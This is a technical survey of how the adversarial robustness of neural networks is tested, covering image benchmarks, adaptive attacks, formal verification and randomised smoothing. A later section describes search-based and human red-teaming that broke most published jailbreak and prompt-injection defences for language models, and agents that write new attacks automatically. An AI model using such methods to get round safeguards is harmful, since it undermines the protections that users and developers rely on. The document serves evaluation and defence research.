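RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack and ranks them, but it accepts only those that meet three conditions. According to Croce and colleagues, a network's gradients must generally not be zero, it must always give the same output for the same input, and it must not solve an optimisation problem while producing that output. A leaderboard can exclude networks on which its attacks tend to fail, but a certification scheme that did the same would be banning designs because its test does not work on them. The scheme could reasonably ask the manufacturers of such networks for other evidence.

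RobustBench also invites researchers to submit results from attacks adapted to a particular defence, and lists the lowest known robust accuracy beside AutoAttack's figure. The difference matters at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking, where the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255:

| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
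| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

MeanSparse is a step added to a network after training to suppress small variations in its internal signals. It seems to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack by one or two points. But when an attack replaces this step with a smooth substitute to compute gradients, the two networks modified with MeanSparse score below the originals. The network with the highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's survey, 75.28%, therefore ranks second, behind one with 73.71%.

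For 16 of the 98 defended networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, the lowest known score is below the one from AutoAttack. The difference is less than half a point for 12 of them and between two and 11 points for the other four. This suggests that AutoAttack is usually accurate for the kinds of network that RobustBench accepts, but the evidence is weak because some of the other 82 networks may never have been attacked in another way.

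RobustBench's ImageNet ranking uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, so it has no best score at 8/255. At 4/255, the highest AutoAttack score that Bunzel lists is 62.12%, for a network that classifies 78.80% of unaltered images correctly. That network also uses MeanSparse, so its score may be too high for the same reason. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so these records are about two years old.

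A network that ranks high for robustness can still perform poorly in fog. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks from the robust ranking classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. They add that training on attacked images does help on average across all types of corruption.

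### When the label is no longer right

A perfect score may not be possible, or even desirable. The budget is supposed to limit changes to ones that leave the correct answer the same, but CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are already hard to recognise. A strong attack on a robust network can change such an image enough that a person would also see a different animal. The benchmark still counts the network's answer as a mistake because it doesn't match the original label.

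Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network, showed people images that had fooled it (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). They estimated that human accuracy would also level off at about 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. The human test was small, so the figure is approximate.

Outdated labels make a network look less robust than it is, whereas a weak attack makes it look more robust. A standard that required 95% at this budget might favor a network that keeps labels people would reject. Testers can address this by having people check a sample of the successful attacks or by choosing a smaller budget.

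### The same attack in different software

Testers rarely program attacks themselves; they take them from software libraries, which differ. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises results from AttackBench, a project that tests the attacks instead of the networks. The project covers 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and gives every attack the same limit on the number of times it may run the network or compute a gradient.

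AttackBench scores each attack by its *optimality*. For each network, it plots how accuracy falls as the budget grows, once for the attack being scored and once for the best result any attack achieved at each budget. An attack that matches the best curve everywhere scores 100%. Comparing whole curves is more informative than testing at a single budget, because an attack can do well at 8/255 and badly at other budgets.

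Auto-PGD, the search used in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library but 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute gaps like this to small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Other attacks crashed under certain conditions or numbered the classes incorrectly.

An optimality of 26% does not translate directly into points of robust accuracy, and 100% means only that an attack equals the best of those tested. Still, two laboratories could both report testing a product with Auto-PGD and reach very different conclusions. Nobody can repeat a measurement from a test report that names the attack but not the software, version and settings.

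### A defence that AutoAttack overrates

Even a correct implementation of AutoAttack can optimize the wrong objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with dummy classes. Each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes has a dummy partner, so the network has 20 outputs. During training, the network learns to classify ordinary cat images as "cat" and attacked ones as "dummy cat", but its final output reports both as "cat".

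Suppose an attack lowers the score for "cat" to 2.5 while "dummy cat" rises to 4.0 and "dog" to 3.4. AutoAttack is designed to push another output above "cat", which it has done here. But the final answer is still "cat", and AutoAttack's objective doesn't reward lowering "dummy cat" as well. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both scores together and gives more weight to whichever is higher.

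| Training method combined with dummy classes | AutoAttack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 57.18% | 31.32% |

These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the first defence's robust accuracy fell from 25.20% to 10.55%. The tailored attack needed no more computing power than AutoAttack, using 1,000 steps compared with 4,900. A simpler version beat AutoAttack's result on the first defence after three steps.

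This design does not require hidden gradients, randomness or an optimisation problem, so RobustBench's three conditions would not obviously exclude it. The usual signs of gradient masking might not appear either, because the attack fails due to its choice of target. An evaluator would have to examine how the network turns its outputs into an answer and adapt the attack to match. Tailored attacks have a long record of breaking defences, and dummy classes show that this continued after the field adopted AutoAttack.

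### What the ISO/IEC clause leaves out

The two-sentence closing clause of ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, "Measuring adversarial robustness", suggests computing the share of inputs that the network misclassifies under "a fixed maximum input perturbation". It lists FGSM, PGD and "trace variation analysis" as examples of methods that can produce the perturbations. Trace variation analysis is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of networks, and the clause does not explain how it would generate an attack.

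Fixing the budget is sensible, because error rates at different budgets are not comparable. But the clause does not specify the budget's value, how to measure its size, the number of steps, the step size, the loss or the software. It also does not specify whether images that the network misclassified before the attack count as errors. For the network with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, the error rate is 24.7% if they count and 19.6% if they are excluded.

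The clause also does not mention gradient masking, attacks that work without gradients, combinations of attacks or attacks adapted to the defence. The bibliography has no entry for AutoAttack, which was more than five years old when ISO/IEC circulated the draft. A manufacturer could comply with the wording by running FGSM once and reporting the error rate. The clause does not state that the measured error rate is a lower limit on the true one.

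One network in Croce and Hein's study classified 93.52% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, an improved version of an attack named in the clause, reduced this to 89.48%, a drop of about four points. The same search with the DLR loss reduced it to 0.00%. ISO/IEC also lists adversarial testing among its examples of performance-drop assessment, so a manufacturer that had set its threshold at five points and used only the cross-entropy version would have to call the network robust.

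## Testing with attacks adapted to the defence

Yu and colleagues halved the robust accuracy of one dummy-class network by writing an attack for that particular design. Researchers call such an attack adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the developer has completely specified the defence. The attacker may use full knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker may respond to the new version.

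A defence here means anything a developer adds to a network, or changes in its training, to make it resist attacks.

### What an adaptive attack changes

The tester can change the attack's objective, search method and amount of computation, but not the perturbation budget ε, which is part of the threat model.

The objective often matters most. Suppose a developer adds a detector, a second network that screens each image and rejects suspected attacks. An ordinary attack aims only at the classifier, so the detector may well catch it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied a detector for handwritten digits that caught 98% of ordinary attacks. They merged the two networks into one with eleven scores. Ten were the classifier's digit scores, and the eleventh, for "attack", was:

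(detector's score + 1) × highest digit score

The detector's score is positive when it flags an image. If the highest digit score is 6 and the detector's score is 0.5, the eleventh score is 9 and the merged network outputs "attack". If the detector's score is −0.5, the eleventh score is 3 and the network outputs the digit. An attack that makes the merged network output a wrong digit therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. This attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed against the classifier alone.

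Other defences require a different search method. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest signals in each layer, so the scores jump after tiny changes to the image and the slopes are useless for guiding an attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) first ran PGD with 400 steps instead of the developers' 40, but it still found adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the slope over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each of 100 steps, which reduced the robust accuracy of the strongest version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. This attack takes about two million slope calculations per image, but the extra computation helped only because the team had worked out why the slopes were misleading.

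### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal "no free lunch" rule that, for any given attack, a developer can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. For example, multiplying a network's scores by 200 stops PGD with cross-entropy loss, and adding dummy classes misleads AutoAttack. A developer who tries many designs and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score may unintentionally choose one that AutoAttack handles badly.

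AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study. On two of these, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the tailored attacks broke the defence completely. AutoAttack also can't run directly on defences that reject inputs, such as detectors.

Reusing an adaptive attack from an earlier paper carries the same risk. ME-Net deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs the rest before classifying it. Its developers tested it thoroughly, including with a technique that had broken similar defences, but that attack used only one random deletion at each step. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 deletions, robust accuracy fell from 35% to 15% for the basic version, and from 50% to 32% for a version also trained on attacked images.

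### Three rounds of re-evaluation, 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers to propose such methods. They considered attackers who did not know about the detector, those who knew its type but not its parameters, and those who knew everything. Six of the methods were much less effective than their developers believed, even against attackers who did not know about the detector. Attackers with full knowledge evaded all ten. Five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Two methods that worked well on digits had to flag 40% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images to catch 70% of the attacks.

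*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that attacks tailored to combinations of weak detectors defeated them with small changes to the input, and that the combinations were not much harder to fool than the individual detectors.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. Where a step had no usable slope, they replaced it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Where a defence was random, they averaged over its random choices. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. One of the six randomly resizes and pads each image, and its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Averaging over the random choices reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

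According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They examined thirteen defences that had passed peer review at leading conferences, and weakened all of them using only known techniques. The developers of twelve confirmed the results.

The attacks in the re-evaluation were usually simpler than the ones the developers had tried. One development team had combined four objectives in a single loss, and its version of PGD left out the sign function. The re-evaluation instead created an adversarial example that the network classified with high confidence, then moved it back towards the original image until it passed the detector's checks. This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 without a single detection.

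Some defences lost only part of their robustness. In one design, a separate network for each class learns to recognise attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers had done everything right and expected it to resist. But the developers' attack could increase the loss without bringing an image closer to being misclassified, for example by raising all the networks' scores equally. An attack that aimed at one wrong class at a time lowered the robust accuracy of one version from 55% to 37%.

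The true figure could be lower than 37%, because testers can't rule out a better attack. The team doubled the number of steps and added restarts, which reduced accuracy by only one more point, and the defence showed no sign of gradient masking. These are good reasons to think that 37% is close, but the developers also had good reasons to believe the figure was 55%.

### The defence that held up

The two defences that survived the 2018 study both used adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images with their correct labels. The main version looks for network weights that minimise the average, over the training images, of:

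the highest loss that any change within the budget ε can cause

In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD against the network throughout training and trains it on the results, because finding the highest loss exactly is impractical. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the defence's reported robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack later lowered it by only three points, far less than most other defences lost. The reported accuracy of a variant, cascade adversarial training, also held up, because its developers had already attacked it properly and reported a low figure, only about 15% at half the usual budget.

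Several teams added a new defence to adversarial training and reported that the combination was at least as strong. These are results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255:

| Network | Reported robust accuracy | After an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 47% | 47% |
| With thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% |
| With ME-Net | 50% | 32% |
| With k-winners-take-all | 50% | 0.16% |

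Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. The networks differ in size, but the smaller type used with ME-Net achieves over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net appears to have weakened it. This is probably because ME-Net also weakens the attack used during training, and a network trained on weak attacks does not resist strong ones.

Adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes gives a network only limited resistance to changes measured in other ways, and it usually lowers the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

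### Twelve defences for language models

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, face different threats. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model produce content its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. The attacker can write almost anything, so there is no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, and testers count how often the attack succeeds.

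*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated twelve defences against these threats. Three change the instructions given to the model, three train the model on known attacks, four filter its inputs or outputs, and two use a check that is supposed to be hidden from the attacker. The developers had mostly tested these defences with fixed collections of known attacks or with general attack software run with little computing power.

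The team used four kinds of attacker: a gradient-based method, a language model trained by reinforcement learning (using a score for each attempt), an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most promising attempts, and people. All four repeat the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result, selecting the best attempts and updating the approach. For each defence, the team used the attackers it considered most likely to succeed. It checked the successful attacks by hand because automated judges can also be fooled.

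Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the twelve defences, although most of the originally reported rates were near zero. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the search. Training on known attacks did not protect the three defences that relied on it. This fits the experience with images, where only training against attacks optimised during training gave lasting results. MELON, a hidden-check defence, failed on one model in 76% of cases even when the attacker was not told how the defence worked, and in 95% when the attacker was told.

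Over 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in the human contest, and together they beat all 40 challenges. Both people and the search attempted 29 scenarios. People collectively succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because many of them tried each scenario while the search had a single run of up to 800 queries. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

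The search results can also be compared with those for models that had no added defence. The table shows results on AgentDojo, a simulated office and travel environment, for two models from 2025:

| Added defence | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
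| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, whereas the search broke the unprotected model in 75% of cases. A developer who tested any of these defences on that model with the fixed attack would have measured a success rate of 0% and might have credited the defence for it.

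Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on instructions offer no improvement over an undefended model. Their results support this for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text, lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. They believe a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but did not test this. PIGuard, a filter, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the most protection, but with it the model completed only 39% of its users' tasks.

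Later papers show that adaptive testing still varies in quality. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against an early version of its defence until the team adapted them, when between 12.5% and 37.5% succeeded. The early version had achieved its perfect score by rejecting nearly everything, including legitimate requests. The adaptive test in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) included two general-purpose attack tools, whose success rate stayed very low. It also included rewritten attacks that never succeeded, but these worked less well than the originals on the undefended system, so their failure is weaker evidence for the defence than it first appears.

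### How far these results generalise

The four studies cover 44 defences, and only the two based on adversarial training kept their reported results. The 44 were not a random sample, so the failure rate of about 95% cannot be generalised to all defences.

Athalye and colleagues came closest to a complete survey. They took every defence accepted at one conference that claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge, except two with mathematical proofs. Tramèr and colleagues chose one defence for each idea, so the many variants of adversarial training were unlikely to be chosen. To address the suspicion of selective reporting, they state that they published results for every defence they had initially selected. Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve to cover a wide range of techniques, but left out designs in which the model fixes its plan of action before it reads any untrusted material, against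 which their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They note that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

The results are different on RobustBench, which restricts the kinds of defence it accepts. Other attacks have lowered AutoAttack's score there by more than two points for only four of 98 CIFAR-10 networks. The re-evaluations are therefore mainly evidence about new kinds of defence. For these, a good result from the developer's own tests is weak evidence of robustness, even after peer review. A network with ordinary adversarial training and a careful AutoAttack result deserves more confidence.

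Another objection is that real attackers have limited time and money. Athalye and colleagues reply that capping the attacker's computation is not meaningful, because a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues say that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, and that a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster does not offer the kind of security cryptography does.

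This is a good answer to a claim that a system is robust, but it's less convincing when a manufacturer claims only that attacks will take a lot of effort. In the human contest, 11.1% of submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON, so an attacker would need about 250 attempts on average instead of nine. The contest is poor evidence of a defence's effect, though, because participants' skill and effort varied. Submissions against a smaller Gemini model succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), and a filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack.

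The budgets in the language-model study were also limited. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. When it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard.

Whether the attacker has full knowledge of the defence is a separate assumption. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) raised the possibility that a defence might fail against an attacker with full knowledge but hold against one who can only send queries, and studied nine defences with this in mind. More recent evidence on systems in use suggests that secrecy offers limited protection. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images slightly so that commercial AI models would misperceive them. Without access to the models' internal workings, they ran ordinary PGD on publicly available networks and relied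 on the changes also working on the commercial models. In tests of misidentifying people or evading filters for sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. They regard these rates as lower bounds, because a real attacker could try several versions of an image and use the best.

Results for defended networks do not apply directly to undefended ones. AutoAttack, the standard test, reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0%, so an adaptive attack could not lower it further. The risk that the standard test overstates robustness is greatest when a product contains extra steps, such as image compression or a filter, whether or not the manufacturer added them for security. This distinction does not hold for language models, since the fixed attack missed the weakness of GPT-5 Mini before anyone had added a defence.

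### AI systems that write the attacks

Adaptive testing has depended on a few specialists, and the same names appear in all four studies. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could replace such specialists. Language models have since made this less certain, because they can read a description of a defence and write code to attack it. In the 2025 study, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning received the methods section of each defence's paper.

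*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can adapt attacks to image defences. An agent receives the paper and code for a defence and must produce images that defeat it. The test set has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 that instructors had rewritten as clear exercises. One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations, evidently in large part because the real code was messier. The best result on the real implementations was 21%, from an agent that broke 54% of the exercises.

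Researchers had already published successful attacks on some of these defences, and the models might have seen those papers in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this inflated the scores much, because giving an agent the paper that described the successful attack did not significantly improve its results. The scores date from early 2025 and are weak evidence of what agents can do now, because much stronger models have appeared since.

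In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new attack algorithms for language models, then tested and improved them in a continuous loop, starting from more than 30 existing methods. Against a model that screens requests for dangerous content, the best existing method succeeded in 47.5% of 40 test cases and the best new one in 80%. Against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 82% to 100%, even though the agents had developed the new algorithm on unrelated models and a different task.

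The agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning known methods, and they did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. The result is therefore limited evidence that agents can invent new attacks, but much of the specialists' work also relied on known methods. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, broke all thirteen defences they examined with existing techniques. *Claudini* proposes making this kind of automated research the minimum for evaluating any defence.

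If agents can do the adapting, a laboratory could tailor an attack to each product instead of running the same software on all of them. Attackers could also adapt their attacks with less work, so test results would go out of date faster. MetaSecAlign was published in July 2025 with a success rate of 2% under fixed attacks, and about three months later the search reached 96%. A pass therefore needs a date and a record of which attacks were tried and how much computation they used.

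Retesting also requires a product that still runs. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable defence papers with public code but, after a few hours of work on each, could reproduce only 46. Most failures came from outdated software or missing instructions. An inspector repeating a test three years later could have the same trouble unless someone has preserved the complete system.

### Auditing with mislabelled training images

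The canary audit by Jung and Szyller looks for weaknesses by changing the training data rather than the attack. It gives a few images, called canaries, wrong labels and then runs an ordinary PGD attack with 20 steps.

In the network described earlier, a budget of 4/255, half the usual size, was enough to restore the true label on 61.13% of the canaries the network had learned. The canaries had little effect on the standard score: robust accuracy was 49.43% without them and 51.31% with them.

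Jung and Szyller also used the audit to compare the standard form of adversarial training with two variants, MART and TRADES. Ordinary attacks succeeded on 35% to 39% of images for all three, but the audit recovered 91% of the learned canaries with the standard form, 89% with MART and 64% with TRADES. A ranking by robust accuracy would not reveal this difference.

The audit also covered two methods that certify a radius around each image within which the answer cannot change. With one of them, the guarantee was weaker for canaries, whose average certified radius was 0.061, compared with 0.449 for normal images. No attack succeeded within a certified radius, so the audit found no case where the guarantee was false.

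The wrong labels themselves make canaries easier to attack, so these recovery rates do not estimate how often a network will fail in use. When the auditors picked images and wrong labels at random for a TRADES network, they still recovered 52% of the learned canaries, compared with 64% for carefully chosen ones and 39% for ordinary attacks on normal images. About half of the gap between carefully chosen canaries and normal images therefore appeared without any search for weak spots. On ImageNet, the networks learned 2% to 15% of the canaries, so the group left to test was small and possibly unusual.

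The audit also requires control over training, because the auditor has to train a new network on data that includes the canaries instead of testing the network that the manufacturer sells. A manufacturer could use the results to choose between training methods, but an inspector who receives only the finished product cannot run the audit.

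## Proofs and certified bounds

No attack broke the certificates in the canary audit. This is expected, because a correct certificate covers every change of the stated size, including those no attacker has thought of yet.

In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to settle an exact question about a network, such as whether any change of up to 8/255 per colour value can alter its answer for a given photograph. The verifier either proves that no such change exists, finds a counterexample, or reaches no conclusion, often because it runs out of time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it recognises every true property. A sound but incomplete verifier never certifies a fragile network, though it may fail to certify a robust one.

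### Interval bounds on two neurons

A typical neuron, one of the simple units in a network, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and two neurons:

first neuron = x + y, or 0 if that is negative

second neuron = x − y, or 0 if that is negative

margin for "cat" = first neuron − second neuron − 0.1

At x = 0.5 and y = 0.3, the neurons output 0.8 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.5 and the answer is "cat".

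Interval bounds replace each number with a range, so a few additions and subtractions can cover infinitely many inputs. If each input may change by up to 0.1, x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.2 and 0.4. The first neuron then lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and the second between 0 and 0.4. The margin is at least 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the answer stays "cat" for every input in these ranges.

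With a budget of 0.15, the first neuron can fall to 0.5 and the second can rise to 0.5, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.1. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove robustness. It isn't a counterexample either, because the first neuron reaches its minimum only at x = 0.35 and the second reaches its maximum only at x = 0.65, so no input produces both values.

With a budget of 0.3, y can fall to 0 while x stays at 0.5. Both neurons then output 0.5 and the true margin is −0.1, so this input is a counterexample.

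### Abstract interpretation and solvers

Intervals are the simplest form of abstract interpretation, which computes with sets guaranteed to contain every possible value. More refined versions also track how neurons depend on the same inputs. At a budget of 0.15, the second neuron never exceeds the line 5/6 × (x − y + 0.1). Substituting this line for the neuron shows that the margin is at least x/6 + 11y/6 − 11/60. This bound is lowest at x = 0.35 and y = 0.15, where it equals 0.15. Because the margin is always positive, the method proves robustness at this budget, which intervals could not do.

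Solvers can find the exact answer by treating each case separately. If x is at least y, the margin equals 2y − 0.1, which is at least 0.2. If x is less than y, the second neuron is zero and the margin is at least 0.4. The true minimum is therefore 0.2.

The number of cases to check can double with each neuron that might or might not be zero, so 50 such neurons allow up to about 10¹⁵ combinations. Many current tools use a compromise called branch and bound, which starts with bounds that are fast to compute and splits the problem only where those bounds are inconclusive.

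### ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC published its standard on formal methods in August 2023. It presents formal methods as a complement to statistical analysis, which can demonstrate robustness but not prove it. Its procedure is to describe the system as a mathematical model, define the requirement mathematically, and use a formal method to check whether the model meets the requirement.

The requirement can be local or global. A local requirement concerns one sample input, for example that the network must classify a car photograph as a car under every rotation of up to five degrees. ISO/IEC notes that such a guarantee does not extend to other photographs. A manufacturer that proves robustness for 40% of its test images therefore still needs statistics, including a confidence interval, to estimate the proportion that would be provably robust among the images its product will process in use.

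A global property covers all possible inputs. It is easier to write down when each input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, than when the inputs are thousands of colour values.

A stability criterion must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. The clause sets no minimum for the range of inputs, so a manufacturer could satisfy it with a proof about changes too small to matter. The draft on statistical methods leaves a similar gap in the choice of threshold.

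### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The organisers of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 ranking has 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94% (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Nearly a third of those problems came from one set of tiny text classifiers, and without that set α,β-CROWN settled 91%.

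The table shows the winner's results on six sets of problems. "Parameters" are the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Task | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
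| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet images (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance problems once took from seconds to days each, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

Difficulty depends on a network's architecture and the perturbations allowed, as well as its size. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters and the perturbation budget was only 1/255, yet the winner left 77 problems unsolved. Their attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image, are hard to bound. VGG16 is far larger, but some of its problems change only a single pixel, and Ladner and colleagues give no perturbation sizes. The 18 proofs therefore don't establish that a tool could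 certify a network of this size at 8/255. None of the tasks involved large commercial models like those that Zhang and colleagues misled with slightly altered images.

The creators of several sets removed images that were easy to verify, so these percentages are not robust accuracies. Results on six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier are a better guide to robust accuracy. The winning tool ran on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One CIFAR-10 network classified 57.19% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.49% at 8/255. The tool ran out of time on 1.34% of images, so the network's true robust accuracy on this test set is between about 35.5% and 36.8%.

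Attack testing can't give such a narrow range, but the proof here came with much lower accuracy. The top network on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack at the same budget. Even if a stronger attack lowered the second figure by 20 points, the network would still be well ahead of the certified one on both measures.

The verifiers also made mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong result or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. One tool had 955 such results, partly because of a late programming error, and the winner had one. Another tool, ACT, received credit for proving all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the next best tool proved 123. The α,β-CROWN team, which created that problem set, had mostly excluded images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof could have gone unnoticed. ACT also had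 ten wrong results on other problem sets.

A certification scheme would need protection against this, such as agreement between independent tools or a proof that a simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Strong verifiers are getting easier to build. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, and its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

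### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing obtains a guarantee by sampling. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the standard version in 2019, and *RRISE* (2026) builds on it. The product no longer gives the network's answer for the image itself. It takes a vote instead:

1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
2. Run the network on each copy and count the votes for each class. The class with the most votes is the answer.
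3. Use the count to compute a lower confidence bound, p, on the probability that a noisy copy receives that answer.
4. If p is above 50%, certify an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 9,930 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "cat" is at least about 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

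The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of errors. The noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph, and in the worst case all the misclassified ones lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path. If they make up 1% of the cloud, the boundary is 1.16 from the photograph. An attacker who moves the photograph by less than that leaves the centre of the cloud on the "cat" side of the boundary, so more than half the votes still go to "cat". Cohen and his co-authors proved that no other arrangement is worse.

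The same formula shows why a tiny failure probability offered so little protection in the earlier example of a network with 3,072 inputs. That network failed under Gaussian noise with a probability of about 10⁻²³, which corresponds to ten standard deviations. The standard deviation was only 0.018 per input, so the radius is about 0.18, while a change of 8/255 in every input has an ℓ2 size of 1.74.

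The guarantee has a stated chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence per image, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be false on average. The guarantee also applies only to the voting system, so it does not cover the plain network if a manufacturer certifies the vote but sells the network without it.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that smoothing works with almost any network and that many processors can share the sampling. Even so, according to *RRISE*, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each took more than 1,500 GPU hours. Extra samples also bring diminishing returns, an effect that *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses. If σ is 0.5 and every vote goes to one class, 1,000 samples support a radius of about 1.23 at 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 samples raise it only to about 1.91.

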